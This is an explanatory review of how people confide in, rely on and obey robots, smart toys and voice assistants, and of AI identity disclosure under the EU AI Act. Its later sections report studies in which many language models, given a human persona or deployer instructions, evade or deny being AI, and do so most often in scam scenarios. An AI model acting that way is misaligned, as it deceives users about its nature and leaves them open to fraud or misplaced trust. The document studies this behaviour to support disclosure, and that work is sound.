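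Unlike a teddy bear, a robot such as Moxie can stop responding while its body remains in the child's bedroom, and every family loses it for the same reason at about the same time. Losing an AI without a body can also cause distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Moxie's owners and ChatGPT's users differ too much in age and circumstances for these two episodes to show which form makes people more attached.

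### Who people think is listening

People decide what to confide based partly on who they think can hear it, which is usually obvious with a human friend but less so with a smart speaker or toy. The device looks like a single listener, but the company that runs it may keep recordings that its staff, other people in the home or a hacker might be able to access.

Even before language models, many smart speaker owners knew little about what their devices saved. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the company was keeping their recordings permanently or that they could review them. Very few had ever deleted any. Respondents were especially protective of recordings of children and guests. The figures are dated because the companies have since changed their settings, but a speaker without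 a screen still can't display what it has saved.

This complicates the finding that people confide more in a machine because it won't judge them. Some people may confide in a voice assistant because they wrongly believe that no human can hear them. If they learned that employees could review recordings, they might become as guarded as the people whom Lucas and colleagues told about a human operator.

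Children understand even less about this. In *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds and colleagues (2017) watched children play with two internet-connected toys, Hello Barbie and a talking dinosaur from CogniToys, and interviewed the children and their parents. The children often didn't realise that other people might hear what they said to the toy. Hello Barbie's maker let parents listen to the recordings, so parents could hear a secret that their child had told the doll but wanted to keep from them.

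In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues interviewed ten American parents with children aged 4 to 15. The researchers described the idea of an AI that joins in pretend play and showed the parents storyboards of two borderline cases. Parents thought such an AI could help children who find it hard to join in role play, or help parents take part in family games. They worried that their children might become emotionally attached to it and spend less time with people, and that they as parents would be unable to manage its use. They opposed its use unless how it works and its long-term effects on children were clearly understood.

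The parents were worried by the same features that attracted them. An AI that takes on a character, responds to the child and adapts to what the child says makes a better playmate, but these features may also make it easier for a child to confide in. Ten parents are too few to show how common these views are, and they were judging an idea rather than a toy they had kept at home for a month.

Parents who want to supervise a toy have to weigh their child's safety against the child's privacy. Reading the transcripts may be the only way to discover that a toy has said something harmful, or that a child has told it about being bullied. But a child who confides in a toy bear probably thinks only the bear is listening. An older child who finds out that a parent reads the transcripts may stop confiding in the toy, or in the parent. Parents may reasonably put safety first for a four-year-old, but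 that is much harder to justify for a fifteen-year-old typing to a chatbot.

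## Whether people believe and act on what the AI says

Someone who asks an AI how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge may doubt the answer but eat the rice anyway because checking is a nuisance, or believe the answer and still throw the rice away to be safe. Researchers therefore separate trust, an attitude they usually measure with ratings, from reliance, a behavior they measure by whether people accept or reject what the AI tells them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

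*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set a language model's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when they used this interface, but how far they relied on it did not change significantly. The study could have missed a modest change because it had so few participants, some of whom were short of time. Even so, people who say they trust a robot more than a chat window would not necessarily take more bad advice from the robot.

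### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. As probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

Over-reliance = P(accept | the AI is wrong)

Under-reliance = P(reject | the AI is right)

Neither number means much alone. A person who accepts everything never under-relies, and a person who ignores the AI never over-relies.

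Signal detection theory, a way of measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI. The hit rate, H, is how often people follow right advice, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often they follow wrong advice. F is therefore the same as over-reliance, and H is one minus under-reliance. Two further measures come from them:

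Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 2. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias is a person's general tendency to accept or reject answers, whatever their quality, and a negative value means the person leans towards accepting.

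In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of users reads its answers and another hears them. Anyone who rejects an answer works out the question from scratch and is right half the time, sometimes by returning to the AI's answer.

| Invented example | Text users | Voice users |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
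| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| Bias (c) | −0.45 | −1.08 |
| Questions right in the end | 81 | 81 |

Text and voice users both end up with 81 right answers. Text users accept 70 right answers from the AI and reject 22 answers, then get 11 of those 22 questions right themselves. Voice users accept 76 right answers and reject only 10, then get 5 of those 10 right. A study that reported only final scores would show no difference between text and voice, even though voice users accept far more of the AI's mistakes.

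The tie also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it were right half the time and each group still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, text users would end with about 62 correct and voice users with about 56. If it were right 95% of the time, voice users would do slightly better, with about 93 correct to text users' 91. A habit of accepting answers uncritically that does no harm with a very accurate AI can therefore lead to more mistakes when the same person uses a less accurate one, or asks about a subject the AI answers less accurately.

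Higher trust can make people accept more of an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. That is roughly what would happen if trust made people readier to accept any answer.

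### Why researchers ask for an answer first

If someone already thinks that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the AI agrees, accepting its answer doesn't show that they rely on it. Therefore, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first.

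Studies using this procedure often find that people rely on AI too little. Berger and colleagues pooled ten sets of data, with more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Having to commit to an answer first may have made people less willing to change it than they would be at home, where few write down a guess before asking a smart speaker.

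The AI in those studies mostly gave a verdict or a probability, whereas a chatbot can argue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. In one experiment, a conversation with a language model was substantially more persuasive than a hint that gave only the model's answer.

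The researchers also instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they told people the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, but the difference was not reliable. People started out willing to follow the model and became warier only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

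The questions were hard enough that students in a pretest got 47% right when choosing between two options, so participants had little knowledge to check the model against. People will probably do better on subjects they know. But whatever form an AI takes, its users often don't learn of an error soon. They will notice a wrong train time when they get to the station, but may never find out that an explanation of a medical symptom was wrong.

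### Adding a voice and changing a voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on whether a voice makes an AI's answers more believable. 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone got the same answers, but some people only read them, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The researchers separately varied whether each answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

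People who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy they thought the system was, how risky it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The system's use of "I" mattered only for some topics, making answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but career advice less accurate and riskier.

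The accuracy result is good evidence that adding speech can change how people judge identical words. It is weak evidence about reliance, because participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers and the researchers didn't compare right answers with wrong ones. With more than 2,000 people giving 20 ratings each, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. Participants who heard the voice could also read the words, unlike someone using a smart speaker.

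A more recent experiment, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), measured behavior but compared two voices. It gave 81 people short descriptions of a patient's symptoms with three possible diagnoses. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation the researchers had scripted, and chose again. The recommendation agreed with the person's first choice in half of the 648 trials and contradicted it in the other half. Half of the cases used an expressive voice with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the rest used a flat, lowered voice. No text appeared with either voice.

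When the AI contradicted people in only two or three spoken sentences, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Part of that gap is inevitable, since agreement gives people no reason to switch. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point on average, while contradiction hardly lowered it. People who kept their diagnosis after being contradicted became a little less sure, and those who switched were slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one.

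The two voices had indistinguishable effects, even though participants rated the expressive one as more humanlike, warmer and more trustworthy. This result is fairly firm for confidence. The effects of agreement and contradiction differed by about a point, and the data make it unlikely that the choice of voice changed this difference by more than a third of a point. The result is much less firm for switching diagnoses, because people rarely switched after the AI agreed with them, which makes the estimate very imprecise. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so a voice that people could mistake for a human's might have more influence.

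These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two experiments varied voice in different ways. Cohn and colleagues compared a synthetic voice with no voice, while Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave everyone a voice and changed how human it sounded. Any clear voice might make an answer seem a little more accurate, and adding breaths and hesitations might make no further difference. A voice might also change what people say about an answer without changing what they do with it. Neither experiment can rule that out, because Cohn and colleagues collected only ratings and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had no group that read the advice.

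The diagnosis experiment also cannot show over-reliance. The researchers, who are not doctors, did not judge which diagnoses were correct, so we don't know whether people who switched gave up a good answer for a bad one. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a newer study of persuasion, found that language models changed people's opinions in both text and spoken conversation, but it compared each with a control conversation, not with the other. The spoken group had only 24 people, who could also see a transcript.

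### Checking an answer by ear

One experiment, which predates chatbots, did compare reading with listening and record what people accepted. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used a system that answered factual questions from Wikipedia, with questions chosen so that half its answers were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each group had 75 people. Some participants saw or heard a single sentence of evidence with the answer, and others a whole passage.

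| Evidence given with the answer | Correct decisions, reading | Correct decisions, listening |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Whole passage | 77.6% | 70.4% |

With one sentence of evidence, listeners did about as well as readers, accepting 34% of the wrong answers against 32% for readers. But with the passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, listeners did clearly worse than people who read the same words. Nearly two-thirds of the listeners found the passage too long, while more than 85% of the readers thought it was the right length.

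González and colleagues explain this with research on listening. Speech keeps going, so a listener can't dwell on a phrase or go back to an earlier one. People tend to remember less of what they hear than of what they read, and hearing a passage again may help less than rereading it. It is also tiring to pay attention to speech for a long time. The participants had only one task to do, at a computer, and someone cooking or driving would probably have found it harder.

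The wrong answers that fooled people show why being able to reread matters. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and gave as evidence a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. Evidence like this, which sounded plausible but didn't answer the question, caused about 60% of people's mistakes. Many readers missed that the sentence didn't mention adoption, but a reader can reread it to check, while a listener has to notice the first time they hear it.

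Screens also let people check answers in ways that speech doesn't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. It identified three features of the replies that were likely to affect reliance: explanations, clickable sources and inconsistencies, meaning statements that can't all be true. A user reading the reply can open a source or compare two sentences that disagree. A smart speaker can say "according to Wikipedia", but a listener has to take that on trust unless they remember the answer, pick up another device and search.

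A voice assistant usually gives one answer, with nothing to suggest that other sources disagree. Text chatbots often do the same, but their users already have a screen on which to look further. Among the people González and colleagues gave evidence to, between a fifth and just under half said they would have liked more than one source. Reading several aloud would again make the answer too long. The researchers suggest giving a short answer first and more evidence on request. This would suit a smart speaker better than reading everything out, but it helps only people who think to ask.

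Losing visible sources when answers are spoken may matter less than it seems. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), a study of how search assistants display their sources, cites earlier work showing that people often don't meaningfully inspect sources even when they have them. The loss would then affect the people who check selectively, for instance when an answer about a medicine looks odd, and checking may do the most good in those cases.

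### Obeying robots

The best-known experiments on obeying robots predate language models, and most of them tested whether people would carry out odd requests, not whether they would believe answers to questions. People can comply with a request without believing that it is right. For example, a guest who pours juice on a plant at a robot's request may be sure that the juice is bad for the plant.

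Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow an unusual request, to put books in a bin, when the robot was in the room than when the same robot appeared on video. People watching the video might have complied less often because they misread where the robot was pointing, but the difference remained after the researchers added depth information to the video. People also kept a greater distance from the robot in the room. Perhaps they treated it more like a person and complied because refusing would have been awkward, not because they had more faith in its judgement.

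Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to a house for lunch with a friend who hadn't yet arrived, and the friend's robot received them. For half of the visitors the robot worked properly, and for the others it carried out the wrong choice and drove in the wrong direction. It then asked each visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it gave the password.

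Visitors who met the faulty robot rated it less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. In all, 27 of the 40 visitors poured the juice. Visitors' responses depended more on what the robot asked for than on how well it worked, since they treated requests with reversible effects differently from those with irreversible effects.

In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues analysed how the visitors explained their behaviour. Twenty-six said they had just followed instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or wouldn't normally have behaved that way. Others may have thought the same without saying so. Visitors could reasonably assume that a university would not let a robot ruin anyone's post or plants, so their obedience in the experiment is a poor guide to whether people would obey a robot at home.

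Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had all come in through.

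All the volunteers followed the robot's directions, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

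Following the robot to the back exit could have been reasonable, since a machine built for evacuations might have information about where the fire is. Following its directions to the dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, because people could see that the advice was bad.

Neither the lunch experiment nor the fire experiment compared the robot with another form, though people often cite both as evidence that we trust robots too much. A loudspeaker or an illuminated arrow might have sent just as many people to the back exit. Bainbridge and colleagues did compare two forms, but they were a robot and the same robot on video. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015) compared robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept doing a tedious task on a robot's orders after saying they wanted to stop, and the researchers found that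 the kind of body had no effect. They think the authority people see in a robot may matter more. If so, a uniform or an official label could increase obedience as much as a humanoid shape.

### Newer robots

Recent experiments test advice closer to what people might get from a robot at home. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. More transparent communication from the robot didn't prevent this. The researchers call it overtrust, but whether it is depends on whether the robot or the person was right. A machine's log of when someone took a pill is often more reliable than the person's memory, so following it can be sensible even for someone with doubts.

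A robot's manner may also affect how people treat its advice. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people and a robot took turns examining cubes in an outdoor search, and the robot then recommended answers to a series of puzzles. The researchers had warned participants that it might make mistakes and gave no feedback on its answers. They concluded that people will trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong. Participants heard each recommendation before giving their own answer, so agreement alone can't show whether the robot had changed their minds.

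Studies of robots that run on language models have so far shown little about whether people believe and act on what an AI says. In Darwesh and colleagues' comparison of Pepper with a laptop, people offered volunteering hours, which measure sympathy for a fictional woman more than belief in an AI's answers. Abu-raddaha and colleagues used a crossword, which had right and wrong answers, but they compared trust in the small robot and ChatGPT using ratings from only six people.

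None of these reliance experiments involved a child with a talking toy. The Curio and ToyTalk studies found that children do test toys, but asking a toy to do a sum or telling it something false works as a test only when the child already knows the answer. A six-year-old who asks a toy bear whether a berry in the garden is safe to eat has no transcript to show a parent and may not be able to read one, so the only practical check is an adult who happens to be listening.

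## Saying that it is an AI

People getting advice from an AI often don't know whether it comes from a person. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 503 people in Britain whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. Nearly 63% had, and nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service.

Identity disclosure, in which the AI or a notice tells users that it is an AI, is meant to remove doubt about whether they are talking to a person. An AI that discloses this can still mislead people about whether it has feelings or what it can do.

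### Identity and role

Gausen and colleagues distinguish an AI's identity, which is a fact about the system, from its role, which is a job or part it performs. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity, and no AI can truthfully answer yes. "Are you a maths tutor?" is about a role, so an AI that is teaching someone maths can say yes. They also count "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a woman?" as questions about a role, because an AI can play such a part without denying that it is an AI. Under their rules, the AI may stay in character until the user asks outright whether it is an AI. It must then break character and say that it is, but it can offer to resume the role afterwards.

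This lets people enjoy a story without a disclaimer in every scene. It works less well for questions that only imply the speaker is human, such as "What was your childhood like?", because the rules don't require disclosure for them. The model may receive the same question from someone who set up the story and knows the childhood is invented, or from someone testing whether a match on a dating app is real. A vivid answer would wrongly reassure the second person.

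Children's questions are harder still. A child who asks "Are you a real bear?" may be playing or may actually want to know. The question mentions neither humans nor AI, so a model trained to recognise "Are you a human?" could easily treat it as part of the game.

### A label, a mark or an answer

A label is part of the interface, such as the words "AI assistant" above a chat window or a recorded announcement at the start of a call. It reaches people who would never think to ask. But the company that deploys the AI has to add it, which a fraudster won't do, and people stop noticing labels they see every day. Gausen and colleagues reproduce screens from Claude and Character.AI with the notice in small type. They suggest this may be deliberate, because small type satisfies the rules without spoiling the experience for people who want to be immersed.

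A mark is embedded in the content itself. An audio watermark, for example, is a pattern that software can detect but listeners can't hear. It can help a platform check a recording afterwards, but it is of little use to someone in the middle of a conversation, who would need a detector and have to know how to read the result. The watermark also has to survive compression, and detecting synthetic speech in a live audio stream remains difficult.

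An AI can disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, without a screen or a detector. Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should build this disclosure into the model so that it works wherever someone deploys it, an approach they call "disclosure by design". Its main weakness is that someone has to ask. When scammers clone a relative's voice to demand a ransom, a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is an AI.

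The researchers also considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI identify itself. They decided against it because it would protect only people who had heard of it, it would suit some languages better than others, and attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore.

Gausen and colleagues discuss text and voice, but the same reasoning extends to robots and toys.

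| | Phone line | Social robot | Smart toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Only as a spoken announcement | A sticker, a screen or a spoken announcement | Print on the box or tag, which a young child can't read, or a spoken announcement |
| **Mark in the content** | The caller can't hear it, and the line may damage it | People in the room can't hear it | The child can't hear it |
| **Model's own answer** | Works if the caller asks | Works if the person asks | Works if the child asks in words the model recognises, and understands the reply |

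A spoken announcement works for voice assistants, social robots and smart toys, but only for people who are there when it plays. Someone who joins a call late, or walks up to a robot that is already talking, will miss it.

A robot's body makes it obvious that a machine is present, but not whether a person is speaking through it. Most children who met the robot Robovie denied that a person was controlling it, although one was. People may therefore need to be told when a human is operating a robot, as well as when they are talking to an AI, particularly if people are more willing to confide in a machine when they think nobody is listening.

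### Whether models answer truthfully

The AI Security Institute published two studies in 2026 that tested how models respond when asked whether they are AI. In the earlier one, Gausen and colleagues worded the question 20 ways, such as "Are you a chatbot?" and "Am I talking to a computer program right now?" They asked six models in writing and two of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, aloud as well. They ran each wording ten times under each of 35 sets of standing instructions, for 7,000 written tests per model. They asked the spoken questions in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 spoken tests per model. A language model sorted the replies into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human, and only clear disclosures counted as successes.

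When the instructions described just a helpful assistant, most models said they were AIs nearly every time, although EVI did so much less often. When the instructions gave the model a human name, age and sex, most of the text models said they were AIs less than half the time, even though they had no instruction to hide it. Adding a 200-word description of the character's personality lowered the rate further.

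*RealityTest* classes those 20 questions as machine-generated. To learn what real people ask, the researchers collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined themselves in situations where they couldn't be sure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. In one, "Charlie" from a children's charity texts to ask for a monthly donation and replies almost instantly whenever the person hesitates. Participants typed or spoke what they would say next to find out. They gave 3,152 responses in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

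| What people did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 31% | "Are you a bot?" |
| Asked about the other party's life, feelings or job | 18% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might not manage | 11% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a trick known to work on AIs | 3% | An unrelated request for a pancake recipe |
| Didn't probe at all | 37% | "Can you tell me where you got my number from?" |

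The share who ask directly in ordinary life may well be lower than 31%, since the researchers had told everyone to find out. On the other hand, some of the 37% misunderstood the task and described what they would do, such as writing that they would ask if it was an AI. How people probed depended more on the situation than on their language or whether they were typing or speaking. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match.

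The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 models in text and 6 in speech, using recordings of the participants' voices for the speech tests. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, but no instructions about disclosure. The proportion of truthful answers ranged from 8% (Mistral Large) to 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5) in text, and from 10% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 57% (GPT-Audio) in speech. Models from the same company could differ greatly. In text, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI 13% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. These rates will soon be out of date because developers keep releasing new models.

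The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

| Share of variation explained by | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Type of situation | 16% | 13% |
| Model | 18% | 10% |
| Language | 1% | 3% |

Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the questions that worked worst on it. In speech, "wording" also includes accent, hesitation and any other difference between recordings of the same sentence. The share due to the model depends on which models the researchers chose, so a more varied set of speech models might have raised it. Rephrasing the question can help a user who gets a vague answer, and researchers who test a model with only a few tidy questions can badly misjudge it.

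Disclosure was also rarest in scenarios about financial scams, where mistaking an AI for a person could do the most harm. The estimated rate was 23% in text and 13% in speech, compared with 61% in both for AI companions, whose users generally know they are talking to an AI.

Instructions from the company deploying a model can sharply reduce how often it says that it is an AI. With such instructions, the rate fell below 1.5% for every text model in the earlier study and to between 3% and 27% for the best models in the later one.

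Gausen and colleagues suggest several ways to make models more reliably truthful about being an AI. Developers could reward truthful answers during training, include honesty about identity in the written principles they train a model to follow, or train the model on attempts to make it lie. They could also add a filter that spots questions about identity and replaces evasive replies. The researchers tested the easiest remedy, an added instruction to disclose when asked, and it helped unevenly. For example, it improved GPT-4o's voice answers in every condition, but improved its text answers only when the model had no character to play.

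Neither study tested a robot or a toy, and neither included children's questions. Toymakers normally instruct the model to play a character, and many models became less truthful when they were given one. But those characters were mostly human. A model playing a bear might be more likely to say that it is a computer, or it might keep saying that it is a bear.

### Does speaking make a model less truthful?

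The results of the two studies seem to conflict. In the earlier study, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text. In the later one, all four models tested in both text and speech disclosed this slightly less often in speech. The figures for individual models explain most of the conflict.

| Estimated disclosure in *RealityTest* | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 29.8% |
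| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| Voxtral Small | 54.1% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o (text) and GPT-Audio (speech) | 12.6% | 56.9% |

None of the four models came from OpenAI, because the researchers listed its text and audio models separately and so left them out of the comparison. Those two differ by a wide margin, in the same direction as in the earlier study. Hume's EVI, the other model that Gausen and colleagues tested in both modalities, did better in voice under some instructions and worse under others.

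The earlier comparison was also better controlled, because it used the same 20 questions in text and in speech. *RealityTest* used questions that different people had typed or spoken, and it covered fewer situations in speech. Since wording matters so much, a gap of 1 to 10 percentage points could come from the questions rather than from the use of text or speech.

Whether speech makes a model less truthful therefore seems to depend on the model, perhaps because companies train their text and audio versions differently. A company that has tested its chatbot in text can't assume that the same product will answer truthfully over the phone.

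### How many unsure people would find out

These figures allow a rough calculation. *RealityTest* took the three best models in each modality and tested them again in English. In a role, with no instruction about disclosure, they answered truthfully between 52% and 78% of the time. If 31% of unsure people ask directly:

0.31 × 0.52 ≈ 0.16

0.31 × 0.78 ≈ 0.24

On these assumptions, the model would tell 16% to 24% of unsure people that it is an AI.

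The estimate could be too low, because some people would ask again after an evasive answer, and indirect questions sometimes get a disclosure too. In one set of social media scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in response to 61% of questions about its personal life. People may also infer the answer from a refused video call. The estimate could instead be too high, because it is based on the best models and on people who had been told to investigate. It also leaves out everyone who never became unsure, including people who are confidently wrong.

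Even if every model told the truth every time, the same calculation would give only 31%. Reaching the others takes a label or an announcement that appears whether or not anyone asks.

### What an announcement costs

Companies have a reason to avoid such announcements. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route and offered them a load. The researchers randomly assigned each driver to one of six versions of the call. One version opened by saying that the caller was an AI. Others added interjections such as "well", fillers such as "that, uh", or both. Another combined the disclosure with both interjections and fillers.

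Disclosure reduced drivers' chance of responding by about 11%. The online appendix by Xu and colleagues indicates that these are percentage points, so the response rate fell from about 85% to about 74%. The negative effect of disclosure was almost entirely that fewer drivers responded. It had no statistically significant effect on the length of the call or on whether drivers seemed inclined to accept the load.

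That is a loss to the platform, but not necessarily to the drivers. Some may not have wanted to talk to a machine, and disclosure let them avoid it. Others may have missed work they would have liked.

The version with disclosure, interjections and fillers got about as many responses as the plain undisclosed call, and the share of drivers inclined to accept a load was about 15 points higher. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and offset the drop in responses by making the voice sound more human. Xu and colleagues present this as good news for businesses, and the platform has adopted the humanlike features. The benefit to listeners is less clear, because the voice first discloses that it is a machine and then uses cues that suggest a person. The researchers measured what the drivers did, not who they thought had phoned them, so the experiment can't show whether drivers still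 thought of the caller as a machine by the end of the call.

In the script, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI and then said, "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics." Both statements can be true, but a driver who missed the first over the engine noise would probably think the dispatcher was a person.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required a provider, roughly the company that sells an AI system under its own name, to design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI. Under Article 50(5), this disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

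The duty has two exceptions. One covers some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The other applies when a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that the system is an AI, given the circumstances and context of use.

Section 3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains what "obvious" means. The guidelines, published in July, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under them, a provider should work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target market, and then what an average member of that audience would notice. The exception applies only if there is almost no doubt. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough, because someone can know that and still fail to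 recognise one.

**Robots.** It is more obvious that a robot is an AI when its mechanical parts are visible, and less obvious when it closely resembles a living thing. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts. Such a robot is obviously a machine, but a person might still be operating it. Some people in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment mistook the AI for a human operator even with the robot in front of them. A robot without instructions to imitate a person would probably fool fewer people.

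**Voices.** An AI is more obvious when its voice sounds robotic, so fewer products will qualify for the exception as synthetic voices improve. The European Commission says that a voice system should state at the start of the interaction that it is an AI, and that a distinctive tone isn't enough by itself. It is less certain whether smart speakers qualify. AKOS lists a home AI assistant among the likely exceptions, but the Commission's example covers only AI that is built into a home appliance and does nothing except help run it. The Commission includes general voice assistants in its list of systems that have to disclose.

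The third example is a robotic companion pet that looks very much like a real animal and behaves like one. Its maker can't rely on the exception even though nobody would mistake the pet for a human, so the law evidently covers more than confusion between AIs and people.

Some kinds of disclosure don't count. A provider can't rely only on a manual or terms and conditions, on a vague word such as "assistant", or on a watermark that users can't perceive. (Article 50(2) separately requires companies to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.)

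The guidelines also say that a system must disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and whenever the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about this. This goes further than Gausen and colleagues' rules, because a worried question about a chatbot's childhood could require an honest answer even if the user never mentions AI. The requirement also looks hard to meet with many of the models in *RealityTest*, which often failed to answer when asked directly whether they were AI. The company selling the finished product is responsible for disclosure, so a business that uses another developer's model on its phone line needs to check the model's answers itself.

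### A child and a plush bear

Suppose a company sells a plush bear that uses a language model to talk to four-year-olds. The bear holds a two-way conversation, so Article 50(1) applies unless the exception covers it.

The toymaker can argue that it does. A plush bear looks much less like a live animal than the Commission's robotic pet, and everyone can see that it is a toy. The Commission also accepts that a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game can be obvious even to vulnerable players, and the toymaker could say the same of a talking toy.

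Knowing that something is a toy doesn't tell a child what is talking. The voice could be a recording, a program or a person somewhere else. Most of the children who met Robovie got this wrong, even though they were all at least nine. The video game example applies only if it is clear that nobody else can take part, which isn't clear with a toy connected to the internet. An adult may find it obvious that the bear runs on AI, but the guidelines judge by the average member of the likely audience, and set a lower standard for that person when the audience includes children. The exception also doesn't apply to products open to children and other vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. The toymaker should therefore expect to have to disclose that the bear uses AI.

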